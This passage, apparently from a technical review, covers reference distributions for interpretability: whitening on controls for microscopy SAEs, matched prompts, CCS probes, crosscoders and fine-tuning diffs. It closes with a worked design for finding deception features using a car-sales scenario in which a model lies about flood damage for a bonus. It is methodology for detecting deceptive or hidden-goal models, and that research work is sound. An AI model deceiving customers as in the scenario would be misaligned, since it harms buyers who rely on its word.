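To measure how much of this information the dictionaries keep, the team also trained probes on the reconstructions. Except in the batch task, they used separate experiments for training and testing so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the batch. With whitening, the ICFL reconstructions kept almost all the signal for cell types, batches and the five CRISPR knockouts, and a substantial part of it for the two harder tasks. Without whitening, accuracy was clearly lower for both ICFL and TopK. Allowing more active features also raised accuracy, but by less than whitening did.

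For example, one of the features responds to knockouts of genes that help cells stick together. CRISPR misses some cells, so an image of a knockout also contains cells that look untreated. In five images, an expert marked 93 cells as perturbed and 31 as untreated-looking. The feature aligned with the image regions of all 93 perturbed cells and 4 of the 31 untreated-looking ones. The team chose these images from among the feature's strongest matches, so the numbers may overstate how well it separates the two groups.

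### Whitening or the choice of reference?

The experiment shows that whitening helped, but not that whitening on controls was better than whitening on all cells. Donhauser and colleagues always centered on the controls, and they compared control whitening only with no whitening. In the two-axis example, whitening on the target already raised the share of sadness from 5% to 50%. Much of the benefit could therefore come from reducing the dominant directions by any method.

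How much the reference matters depends on how common the signal is. Choose units in which untreated cells have a variance of 1 along some direction, and suppose that a fraction $p$ of all cells received a perturbation that shifts them by $\delta$ along it. The variance across all cells is then $1 + p(1-p)\delta^2$. Whitening on controls leaves the shift at $\delta$, while whitening on all cells reduces it to

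$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1 + p(1-p)\,\delta^2}}.$$

Whitening on all samples reduces a shift of 5 caused by one knockout in a thousand to 4.94, so the two references are almost equivalent. If a fifth of all cells respond in the same way, for instance because many knockouts make cells sick, the shift falls to 2.24. A control reference should matter most for effects that many perturbations share. Similarly, it should matter more for sadness in a collection where half the letters are sad than in one where only one letter in a thousand is.

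The limited evidence from microscopy fits this picture. Ando and colleagues mention that the earlier factor-analysis method worked equally well when fitted to untreated or treated cells. According to the Carpenter-Singh Lab's *How to Normalize Cell Painting Data*, the lab usually normalizes each measurement using its median and spread across all wells on a plate. The guide adds that this works well if each plate holds a random sample of treatments and all plates have similar proportions of active ones, as in typical screens. Neither case involves whitening or a sparse dictionary, so someone still has to train the models for the missing comparison.

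Control whitening also left 77 features that respond to the experimental batch at the threshold in the table. At a stricter threshold 11 remained, while no feature was that selective for any gene or gene group. Batch features can remain because whitening rescales a nuisance without deleting it. Suppose that along one direction the controls from half the batches center on +10 and the rest on −10, with a variance of 1 inside each half. The total variance is 101, so whitening divides by about 10. The two halves now center on about +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 inside each. The gap no longer dominates the loss, but a feature can separate the two halves as cleanly as before. A sparse dictionary also represents rare, distinctive patterns well, and a batch that supplies only a few of the images is that kind of pattern.

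### Why more features died

In Evo1, whitening on all activations removed the dead features that centering had left. Donhauser and colleagues found the reverse, counting a feature as dead if it was active on less than one input in 100,000 late in training.

| Dead features, out of 8,192 | Without whitening | With whitening |
|---|---|---|
| ICFL | 55 | 341 |
| TopK | 7,640 | 8,026 |

Only 166 TopK features were still alive after whitening. Each input activates 100 of them, so the average live feature is active on more than half of all inputs, and the code is hardly sparse. Such a code can still preserve information, which would explain why the TopK reconstructions did about as well as ICFL's in the probing tests. But the TopK features were less selective than ICFL's, and on the larger model their selectivity fell further while ICFL's improved.

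The results may contradict those for Evo1 partly because dead features were counted at different times. The Evo1 count of zero was made before the SAEs were trained, whereas Donhauser's team counted at the end of training. Features may start alive on whitened data and die later, and the team reports that TopK training on whitened data was highly unstable. Whitening did reduce the number of dead features for the image generator FLUX.1, but the comparison was with uncentered activations. Donhauser's team centered its vectors both with and without whitening, so whitening could not help by removing an offset.

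The reference may also be responsible. Whitening on all activations gives the training data equal variance in every direction, but whitening on controls guarantees this only for the controls. Donhauser's controls were all HUVECs. If the dictionary's training images included other cell types, a direction that separates cell types might have a variance of 0.01 among HUVECs and 1 across the training data. Whitening would raise its training-data variance to 100. A few such directions could recreate the imbalance that caused dead features in Evo1. Computing the effective rank of the whitened training data would show whether this happened.

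Whitening also stretches directions that contain little but noise, and a feature that starts along one of them may have no consistent pattern to learn. No published experiment distinguishes between these explanations. Anyone who whitens on controls should count dead features again after training, because whitening may not have eliminated them.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Microscopists often call whitening "sphering". Several teams have tested it on images from Cell Painting, a widely used method that stains eight parts of the cell. *Learning representations for image-based profiling of perturbations* (Moshkov, Bornholdt et al., 2024) used three datasets from one institute and checked whether treatments with the same biological effect had similar vectors. *Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling* (Arevalo, Su et al., 2024) compared ten correction methods on data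 from up to five laboratories. *MorphoHELM* (Hayir, Crawford and Lu, 2026) built a benchmark for image representations and varied the processing steps.

| Work | Reference for whitening | Compared with | Effect of whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshkov and colleagues | Untreated wells | Raw features | About 50% better on average |
| Arevalo and colleagues | Untreated wells | Features already normalized on each plate | No gain across three laboratories; worse across five in a test with 302 compounds |
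| Hayir and colleagues | Wells in each batch, of unspecified type | Pipeline with scaling and PCA | Worse in most cases |

The MorphoHELM results are therefore not clear evidence against using controls as the reference, because the whitening may have included treated wells. The other two teams did use controls, and their disagreement probably has more to do with what they compared whitening against. Moshkov and colleagues compared it against raw features, so their measured gain includes any improvement that other normalization methods would also have produced. They also chose the stabilizing constant that scored best on the test itself, which makes the gain larger than a new user should expect.

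Arevalo and colleagues had already centered and scaled each plate on its own untreated wells, which left less variation for whitening to remove. The remaining differences were between laboratories, and they were stronger when the laboratories used different microscopes. Whitening applies a single linear map to all the data, so it cannot undo distortions that differ between laboratories. After whitening across three laboratories, the wells with a given compound still formed a separate cluster for each laboratory. Methods that use laboratory labels and make local adjustments, such as Harmony and Seurat, did better. But in Moshkov's tests, Harmony did worse than whitening. The team attributes this to Harmony correcting for one labelled source of variation, while their technical variation came from several sources at once.

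Small differences between methods in Arevalo's hardest test, which has tens of thousands of compounds and only a few wells for each, are weak evidence that one method is better. Hayir and colleagues shuffled the compound labels at random, which made them meaningless, yet one method's overall lead over the uncorrected data shrank only from 0.04 to between 0.02 and 0.03.

Hayir and colleagues found that whitening could help when they averaged several wells per treatment before comparing treatments, but tended to hurt when they looked for the nearest match to a single well. They suspect that whitening overcorrects in the second case, when biological signal is entangled with batch differences.

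Noise is another possible explanation. Suppose that whitened wells have a variance of 1 in each of 192 directions, and that a drug shifts them by 5 along one direction. Two wells with this drug then have an average cosine similarity of about $25/(25 + 192) \approx 0.12$. The similarity between wells with unrelated drugs averages zero, but its standard deviation is about 0.07, so among a few hundred such wells, many will match better by chance. Averaging five wells per drug cuts the noise variance to a fifth and raises the same-drug similarity to about 0.39, well above most chance matches. Ando's team also averaged over many cells, which may be why the weak components were so useful. Without averaging, it may be better to stretch those components less by adding a larger constant before dividing.

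Whitening on controls can also leave plate-position effects in the data. If every copy of a compound sits in the same position on its plate, a position effect makes the copies look alike. Controls usually occupy only some positions, so whitening does not shrink effects that occur elsewhere and may even stretch them. *A Decade in a Systematic Review* describes a case in which whitening raised the share of compounds with reproducible profiles from 18–37% to 83–84%, but notes that plate layout may have influenced the result. Moshkov and colleagues acknowledge that their control wells may not capture all of this variation. On a set of 301 compounds, Hayir and colleagues found that excluding matches in the same plate position reduced accuracy more than excluding matches from the same institution. Controls therefore meet the second validity condition only if every nuisance that affects the target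 data also affects them.

### Separating batch effects without labels

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, take a different approach that needs neither controls nor batch labels to find the directions. They whiten a model's representations and then apply independent component analysis (ICA). Whitening leaves the rotation open, so ICA chooses a rotation $R$ and computes

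$$s = R\,W(x - \mu),$$

so that the entries of $s$ are as statistically independent as possible. In a large masked autoencoder for cell microscopy, this separated batch effects from biological variation and substantially improved how well later predictions generalized to new data.

Their theory explains why the axes might be meaningful. If someone trains the same kind of model twice, the two internal representations agree up to a rotation, a reflection, a shift and a small error $\epsilon$, provided that the later layers do not distort distances much. ICA removes the remaining freedom except for the order and sign of the components, and the error becomes

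$$\epsilon' = K\epsilon + K'\epsilon^2.$$

The constants $K$ and $K'$ depend partly on the variances of the principal components. This makes the components reproducible, but it does not guarantee that they correspond to real factors such as batch or drug. To guarantee that, the theory also requires a similar condition on how the real factors produce the images, and a model that reconstructs its inputs perfectly.

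The researcher still has to work out which components represent the batch, because ICA returns them in no particular order. Batch labels would help, and so would controls, since a component that differs between batches of untreated cells cannot be a drug effect. The number of components cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so ICA gives a much shorter list than an SAE dictionary. ICA also relies on batch and biology varying independently. If each batch contains only one treatment, the two change together, and ICA has no basis for separating them.

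## Subtracting neutral text, matched prompts or a base model

Language models have no ready-made control condition, so researchers have to make their own. They may collect neutral texts, write a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect, or run the same text through an earlier version of the model. Subtracting the reference activations removes what they share with the target activations and leaves every difference between the two, including unintended ones.

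| Reference | What cancels | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral texts | What the neutral texts have in common, or the directions in which they vary | The signal, plus anything else that sets the target texts apart |
| A matched prompt | Everything the two prompts share | The intended difference and any accidental ones |
| The base model on the same text | Everything the two models represent identically | All effects of the later training, including side effects |

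### Emotion vectors and neutral transcripts

Sofroniew and colleagues used two references to build their emotion vectors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. The team averaged the activations of each story from the 50th token onward, where the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged over all the stories for an emotion. From this average $m_e$ they subtracted the mean over all emotions:

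$$v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k} m_k.$$

Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so the topics cancel, as does the short-story format. Whatever separates all 171 emotions from a flat report also cancels, so the vectors can distinguish sadness from joy but don't capture emotionality in general. Text length cancels only if the sad stories are on average as long as the others.

The second reference is a set of emotionally neutral transcripts. The team computed their top principal components, enough to explain 50% of the variance, and projected these out of the emotion vectors. If the columns of $U$ are the components, the cleaned vector is $v_e' = v_e - UU^\top v_e$, and for any activation $x$

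$$v_e' \cdot x = v_e \cdot (x - UU^\top x).$$

Cleaning the vector once therefore gives the same readings as projecting the components out of every activation, and the activations stay intact for other questions. (This holds for dot products. Cosine similarities also depend on the lengths of the vectors.)

The 50% rule sets the share of variance to remove, but the number of directions it removes depends on the model. When one component accounts for more than 99% of the variance, the rule removes only that direction. If the variance were spread evenly over all directions, the rule would remove half of them, along with half the squared length of a typical vector.

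Sofroniew's team notes in a footnote that the projection reduced some token-to-token fluctuation, but that the qualitative findings also hold with the raw vectors, so the projection probably didn't create them. This is weaker evidence that the transcripts were neutral, because the projection could have removed a third of the vectors' emotional content without changing the qualitative findings. The projected vectors did keep enough signal to affect the model's behavior. The team asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity a preference score on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

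If neutral transcripts contained emotion, the damage would depend on whether that emotion varied. Constant mild cheerfulness would do no harm if the researcher centered their activations first, since the components would then describe only variation. But if some transcripts were warm and others irritable, one of the main components could run from unpleasant to pleasant. In a simplified space with this axis first and emotional intensity second, let "happy" be $(3, 1)$ and "angry" be $(-3, 1)$. The two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.8. Projecting out the first axis leaves $(0, 1)$ for both, which makes them indistinguishable, and each loses 90% of its squared length by the $\sin^2\theta$ rule. An emotion that consists mostly of intensity would hardly change, so the projection could also distort the similarities between emotions.

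### Matched prompts

Sofroniew's team also tested its vectors on prompts in which a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain. Only the number of milligrams differed between prompts, and the emotion readings changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

The advantage of such prompts is that a researcher doesn't have to identify the nuisances she removes. Subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's cancels length if the prompts are equally long, and the same goes for anything else they share. (Replicates in genomics do the reverse, holding the signal fixed to show the nuisance.)

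*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) studies what makes two prompts a good match. Its method subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at the same position and reads the difference with the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix to find the words it makes more likely. Tuomi tested it on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, with the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". In the middle layers, applying the logit lens to each prompt separately gives the same uninformative words, such as "not" and "more". Applying it to the difference gives words like "crispy" and "delicious" in one direction and "grooming" and "Paw" in the other.

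Small mismatches between the two prompts can spoil the result. When Tuomi used a lowercase "the" in only the second prompt, the best food word at layer 20 fell from rank 3 to rank 12. The first token's activation is about 20 times as long as the others, so any mismatch there has a large effect. The token where the researcher reads the difference also matters. In a pair about reading a novel or watching a lecture, ending one sentence with "boring" and the other with "dull" made the difference at layer 1 about ten times as long. Word endings such as "ly" and "ers" then ranked above words related to the novel and the lecture until the last few layers. Tuomi therefore starts both prompts with several shared words and reads the difference at a token they also share.

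The word the model expects next can change what the difference shows. Phi-2 expects "is" after both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", and the difference there shows words for places and for money. After "is", the difference shows cities such as "Tokyo" and currencies such as "yen".

A researcher without a matched prompt can subtract the mean activation of ordinary sentences. Tuomi did this for "My grandmother said that the hot dog was", using 100 English prose sentences of the same length. Food words appeared only from layer 24, whereas with the matched pair they appeared from layer 8. Subtracting the prose mean removes what English sentences have in common at that position, such as the expectation of an article or a comma, but subtracting a matched prompt removes nearly everything except the contrast. Tuomi also reports that a mean over arbitrary web text, which includes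 code, lists and markup, leaves a noisier remainder than a mean over prose. A reference in another format adds the format to the difference, as a confounded control does.

Even closely matched prompts can differ in more than one concept. Tuomi built separate directions for edibility, being a pet and temperature, and found all three in the hot-dog difference. Tuomi then moved the cold-dog activation along each direction at layer 20 and measured food words' share of the combined probability of food and animal words. The share was 3% after adding edibility alone, 1% after removing the pet component alone, and 98% after doing both. Changing temperature made almost no difference, so a difference vector can contain a real component that has little effect on the behavior.

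Averaging over several baselines reduces such accidents. Tuomi subtracted the activations for "cold dog", "angry dog", "old dog", "pet dog" and "stray dog" from the activation for "hot dog", then averaged the five differences. This equals $t - \bar{b}$, where $t$ is the target's activation and $\bar{b}$ is the average baseline. Averaging mostly removes the peculiarities of single baselines but not those of the target, so some of the temperature sense of "hot" will probably remain. In Pythia-1.4B, averaging moved the highest-ranked food word at "dog" from rank 17 to rank 3.

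Tuomi selected the published examples from several hundred readings as the most illustrative, so they don't show how often the method works. Failing to find food words also isn't evidence that the concept is absent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest-ranked food word at "dog" ranked only 20th even after averaging, yet a linear probe distinguished the two kinds of dog almost perfectly.

### Keeping a random word from capturing a probe

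Matched pairs can also replace labels. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe on pairs such as a film review followed by "positive" and the same review followed by "negative". Exactly one ending is correct, so the probe should give the two versions confident probabilities that add up to 1. Burns's team centered and scaled the activations for the "positive" and "negative" versions separately to cancel the difference between the endings themselves.

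Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that this doesn't cancel enough. They added one of two random words to the end of each pair's prompts, and the probes learned to detect the word instead of the correct answer. This is surprising, because both members of a pair contain the same word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain it by supposing that the model also represents combinations of the word and the ending. In simplified form, the difference within pair $i$ is

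$$d_i = c + t_i f + w_j,$$

where $c$ is the constant difference between the endings, $f$ is the truth direction, $t_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which ending is correct, and $w_j$ is the extra difference that random word $j$ creates. If words and answers are balanced, subtracting the overall mean leaves

$$t_i f \pm \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2).$$

A probe that prefers the larger term may therefore learn the word. Subtracting a separate mean for each word leaves only $t_i f$.

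In practice the researcher may not know what the distraction is. Laurito and colleagues therefore average the two activations in each pair, cluster these averages, and center and scale each cluster separately. The table shows accuracy on Mistral-7B for CCS and for a simpler probe that uses the top principal component of the differences. In the second experiment, each prompt contained a randomly chosen opinion of the film, attributed to a made-up expert.

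| Distraction | Probe | Normalized together | Normalized by cluster | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random word | Principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Expert's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Expert's opinion | Principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the average of a pair contains no information about the correct answer. This may not hold for film reviews, because both versions contain the same review and their average could reflect its sentiment. If the clusters separated good reviews from bad ones, $t_i$ would be the same throughout each cluster, and subtracting the cluster's mean would remove $f$ too. The accuracies suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale, probably because the added words were more conspicuous than the sentiment.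 Clustering also didn't help when the wording of the instructions changed the probe's accuracy, because there was no separate distraction to remove.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) helps explain why CCS picks up conspicuous features. Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only the part of the CCS loss that rewards confidence. On film reviews, the resulting probe directions had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component, so this part of the loss pulls the probe towards high-variance directions. They propose using the sum of each pair, which contains what the two versions share, as well as the difference. A good direction has little variance in the sums relative to its overall variance. They also found that CCS was unreliable on datasets whose pairs differ in more than one feature. Better training may not fix this,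 because the fault is in the reference.

### Directions in which paraphrases differ

A researcher can also vary wording on purpose instead of holding it fixed. If paraphrases have the same meaning, the directions in which their activations differ should be nuisance directions. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) built 1,400 groups of sentences on this idea in *Invariant Features in Language Models*. Each group has one original sentence, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. For "What is the official language of France?", one paraphrase is "Which language holds official status in France?", and one sentence with a different meaning is a question about the currency.

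Let $S_{\text{para}}$ be the average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ over the paraphrases, where $\Delta$ is a paraphrase's activation minus the original's, and let $S_{\text{change}}$ be the same average for the changes of meaning. The method ranks directions by

$$\frac{v^\top S_{\text{change}}\, v}{v^\top (S_{\text{para}} + \varepsilon I)\, v}.$$

This is the ratio from cPCA++ with a stabilising constant. The top directions are supposed to carry meaning, and the method treats everything perpendicular to them as nuisance.

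To test the split, Dasgupta and colleagues replaced the meaning part of one sentence's activation with that of another sentence. They measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. Across nine models, the divergence was 0.03–0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase, 0.34–0.43 when it had a changed meaning and 0.97–0.99 when it came from another group, so the chosen directions do respond to meaning.

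It is less clear that the rest is nuisance. The team estimated the directions for each group from only ten paraphrases, which can span at most ten of several thousand dimensions. The denominator is just $\varepsilon$ along all other directions. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A direction with a variance of 20 under changes of meaning and 1 under paraphrase scores about 19.8. A direction with a variance of 0.5 under changes of meaning scores 50 if none of the ten paraphrases moved it. So some directions may count as stable only because these ten paraphrases didn't vary along them.

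Whether a paraphrase changes nothing of interest also depends on the question. The paraphrases in this dataset include switches between formal and casual style and between questions and statements. This is reasonable for finding out which fact a sentence is about, but it could ruin the study of sad letters. "I'm heartbroken that she's gone" and "I regret to report her departure" describe the same event, but the second is much less sad. If sadness has a variance of 5 under changes of meaning and 4 under paraphrase, its ratio is only 1.25, and the method will probably discard it.

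Dasgupta and colleagues report evidence against the premise even when the feature of interest is meaning. They swapped the nuisance part between a sentence and its paraphrase, which should hardly matter if that part contains nothing the model uses. In the model they show, the predictions changed noticeably. The changes were larger in later layers and similar in size for paraphrases and changes of meaning. They conclude that the nuisance part probably still contains some meaning. Another possibility is that a more formal word is likely to come next in a formal sentence. In either case, deleting the nuisance part removes information that affects the output.

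Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, turn the same idea into a training objective for a sparse dictionary. An SAE reconstructs activations, but this dictionary reconstructs only the differences that changes of meaning produce. Training also penalises its directions for responding to paraphrases. If $A$ holds the directions as columns, the penalty is the average of

$$\|A^\top \Delta_{\text{para}}\|^2.$$

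Ahtesham and Zhong report that the learned directions generalize to new topics and to kinds of paraphrase absent from training, which eases the worry that a few paraphrases cover too little of the nuisance. But if the paraphrases changed something a researcher wants to study, this generalization makes the penalty more effective at suppressing it.

### The base model as a control

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, for example to turn it into a chatbot. The original, or base model, can then serve as a control. For the same token in the same text, the difference is

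$$\delta(x) = h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x).$$

The text's length, topic and mood are the same in both runs, so they cancel wherever the two models represent them in the same way. A change that fine-tuning makes to every activation remains in $\delta$. If fine-tuning scaled every activation up by 10%, $\delta$ would contain a tenth of the base activation, including the part that represents the text's length. This is a practical concern because Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found larger activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in its base model, as reported in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

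The subtraction also requires directions to keep the same meaning after fine-tuning. *Representational Inertia* (2026) tests this by inserting a base model's activations into the fine-tuned model at a chosen layer, and reports that doing so can reverse the fine-tuned behavior. The later layers can evidently still use the base model's activations, so fine-tuning probably did not rearrange the space completely.

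### Crosscoders and features wrongly labelled as new

A crosscoder is an SAE that researchers train on both models together. It computes one strength $f_j$ for each feature but has two decoders:

$$\hat{h}_{\text{base}} = b_{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}_{\text{chat}} = b_{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

If a concept exists only in the chat model, representing it doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations, so $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore took a near-zero $d_j^{\text{base}}$ as a sign that fine-tuning had introduced the feature.

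Minder and colleagues showed that the reverse doesn't follow, because the usual L1 penalty can produce such features from concepts that both models have. The penalty for a feature is

$$\lambda f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

One cause is the shrinkage that also affects ordinary SAEs. Suppose a concept has strength 5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and $\lambda = 1$. Shrinkage lowers each reconstructed strength by $\lambda/2$, which leaves 4.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The feature looks new even though fine-tuning only made it stronger.

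The other cause is that both models may have a concept but use it on partly different texts. Ideally, one shared feature would cover the texts on which both use it, but the crosscoder can instead learn a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that point in the same direction. If the directions have unit length, the penalty on a text where both models use the concept is $2\lambda$ per unit of strength either way, so it doesn't favor the shared feature.

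Minder and colleagues test for mislabelled features by calculating what multiple of a supposedly chat-only feature best fits the base model's activations and what multiple best fits the chat model's. The ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. By this test, most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder had labelled chat-only in Gemma 2 2B were not specific to chat.

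Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK largely solved the problem. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts, so it doesn't push short directions to zero, and one shared feature takes fewer places than two separate ones. Most of its chat-only features passed the test, and they also mattered for behavior. The team fed base activations into the later layers of the chat model, added the contributions of selected features and measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the real chat model. On the first nine tokens, the more chat-specific half of the selected features closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. Adding every feature closed 78% on those tokens but only 59% over whole responses, so both crosscoders miss a considerable part of what fine-tuning changed.

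The base model is not a perfect control for chat format either. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, which mark where the user's and the model's turns begin and end. A base model has probably seen few of these tokens, so the comparison picks up familiarity with the format as well as chat behavior. But the format is not only a nuisance, because using the chat model's activations at template tokens alone restored about as much chat behavior as the better half of the features did. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in different contexts.

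Subtraction is impossible when two models have different architectures, because their activations may not even have the same number of entries. A crosscoder can still compare them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some of the crosscoder's features for each model and others for what the models share, which makes model-specific features easier to find.

### Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

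A crosscoder mostly reconstructs what the two models share. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) used plain subtraction instead in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a fine-tuned model and its original and averaged $\delta$ at each of the first five tokens. Changes that depend on the text mostly average out, leaving a constant shift. Centering each model on its own mean would delete this shift.

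The team studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. To translate the shift into words, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and recorded which token the model produced. They also added the shift to the tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. For the baking model, the first method produced words like "culinary", and the second made the model answer a request for a joke with a cake recipe.

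They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified the general purpose for 91% of them. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 chances. The agent with the results gave a detailed and largely correct description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

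The shift probably arises because every training text has the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject constantly. When the team replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the shift with the base model's value, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning texts but improved on ordinary text in two of three models. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that inserting base values along any direction made predictions somewhat worse. This shows that a fine-tuned model can differ too much from its base model for the base to be a clean control.

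We can infer little about ordinary chatbots from these successes. Broad chat training left minimal traces or none, and adding ordinary text to a narrow training set weakened the shift considerably, even when there was only a tenth as much ordinary text as narrow text. A mean difference can show only what changes on nearly every text, but chat training probably changes behavior in ways that depend on the prompt.

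One test used the base model from before chat training as the control, so the difference also included everything that chat training had changed. The shift became less distinct, but the agents' scores were not significantly different.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, brought the difference back into the dictionary. They argue that ordinary crosscoders miss narrow fine-tuning because rare, small changes contribute so little to the reconstruction loss. Their version adds a loss on $\delta$ itself and allows only the features outside a shared set to reduce it:

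$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\delta - \sum_{j \notin \text{shared}} f_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2.$$

Shared content no longer dominates this term, much as whitening on controls stops common variation from dominating an SAE. To get more text on which the two models differ, Kassem and colleagues also have both answer the same prompts and run each answer through both models. In all ten models tested, the method found features that controlled the fine-tuned behavior about as well as the mean differences had. By default, the method's training data include the fine-tuning texts where available. This would make the task easier, but they report that leaving those texts out makes no qualitative difference. They also add the features to the base model's activations to check whether that model already had the behavior in latent form.

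*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and fine-tuned models' next-token scores, rather than their activations, on a reference corpus. It collects the tokens that the fine-tuned model scores higher than the base model does. These tokens reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even on unrelated text, so the base model can serve as a control when only the outputs are available.

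Another approach describes the difference in words. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used existing systems that describe a single activation in words. These systems had not been trained on differences, so the team first tested whether they could describe the results of subtraction, using analogies such as king minus man plus woman. At the position of the word itself, 80–87% of the descriptions named the right answer, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. The team then described the differences between models trained to conceal a secret word and the original models, and recovered the word for most of the trained models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, where activations are the same for every prompt, so this comparison doesn't depend on a choice of reference texts. For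 models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, the descriptions were less informative than the best existing methods, but more informative than questioning the model alone.

With all of these methods, researchers still have to decide which parts of a difference matter. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) multiplies the mean difference $\delta$ by a matrix $J$ that approximates how a small change at one layer affects the base model's final layer, then reads $J\delta$, rather than $\delta$, as words. A large shift along a direction that the later layers ignore contributes almost nothing to $J\delta$, while a small shift that they amplify can dominate it.

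## How to choose and test a reference distribution

Choosing a reference distribution starts with the research question. Suppose a researcher wants to find SAE features for deception in chat transcripts. She defines deception as a statement to the user that contradicts the model's own information, when the user has no reason to expect a false answer. This definition excludes honest mistakes and open fiction.

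### What should and should not differ

She writes scenarios in which the model sells used cars. In the deceptive version, she tells the model in the prompt that the Honda has flood damage and the Toyota does not. A customer asks about the Honda, and the model replies that the car has no flood damage. In the honest version, the Toyota has the damage and the Honda does not, so the same reply is true. The model writes its own replies, and she keeps only the pairs in which the two replies match.

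| | Deceptive transcripts | Honest transcripts (reference) |
|---|---|---|
| Car with flood damage | The one the customer asks about | The other one |
| Model's reply | "It has no flood damage" | The same |
| Reason to lie | A sales bonus | The same |
| Words in the prompt | Both cars and the damage | The same, with the cars swapped |
| Length, tone and topic | Varied across scenarios | Varied in the same way |

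If a bonus were mentioned only in the deceptive prompts, features for money would look like features for deception. Length varies in both sets so that we can use the reference set to find the directions associated with length.

Small differences in format are easy to overlook. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined a dataset for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from human writing. One SAE feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But this feature responded mainly to periods and other punctuation. The team read the activations at the last token, where the AI texts tended to have a period and the human texts a space.

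Even in the matched car scenarios, the deceptive reply contradicts the prompt and the honest one doesn't, so a feature for contradictions would look like a feature for deception. The researcher therefore also writes transcripts in which the user asks for a deliberately wrong answer, as in a quiz game. These contain the contradiction without the deception, and she saves them as controls for later.

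### The mildest operation that works

Subtracting the honest activation from the deceptive one in each pair may be enough to find a single deception direction. But an SAE usually trains on individual activations, so length and topic still take up features that could represent deception. The researcher should first train an SAE with its bias set to the geometric median of the activations and no other correction. If it finds features that activate on known lies but not on the controls, she doesn't need to correct further.

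If the nuisance is length, a researcher can use length labels to remove only the part of the activation that predicts length, as *LEACE* does. If the nuisance has no label but lies along a few directions, she can project out the main directions of variation in activations from the honest transcripts. Whitening on those transcripts makes more sense when the nuisance covers many directions or when she may want to study it later.

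Neither of these two is always the milder choice, since projecting out deletes a few directions and whitening rescales all of them.

### Setting the tests first

Among 16,384 features, some will seem to be about deception whatever reference is used. The researcher should therefore decide what counts as success before she reads any of them. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs on networks that solve equations from physics, is a strict example. The team wrote its predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis code. Before training the networks for the final test, it stored a timestamped record with a hash that would reveal any later change to the code.

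She also divides her scenarios into three groups: one to estimate the reference statistics, one to choose settings and one to run the final tests. The two versions of a scenario share most of their words, so both must go into the same group.

### Held-out negative controls

The first test uses honest transcripts that played no part in estimating the reference. The researcher splits them into long and short ones, labels the long ones deceptive, and runs the whole analysis. None of these transcripts contains a lie, so any "deception feature" she finds is a false positive.

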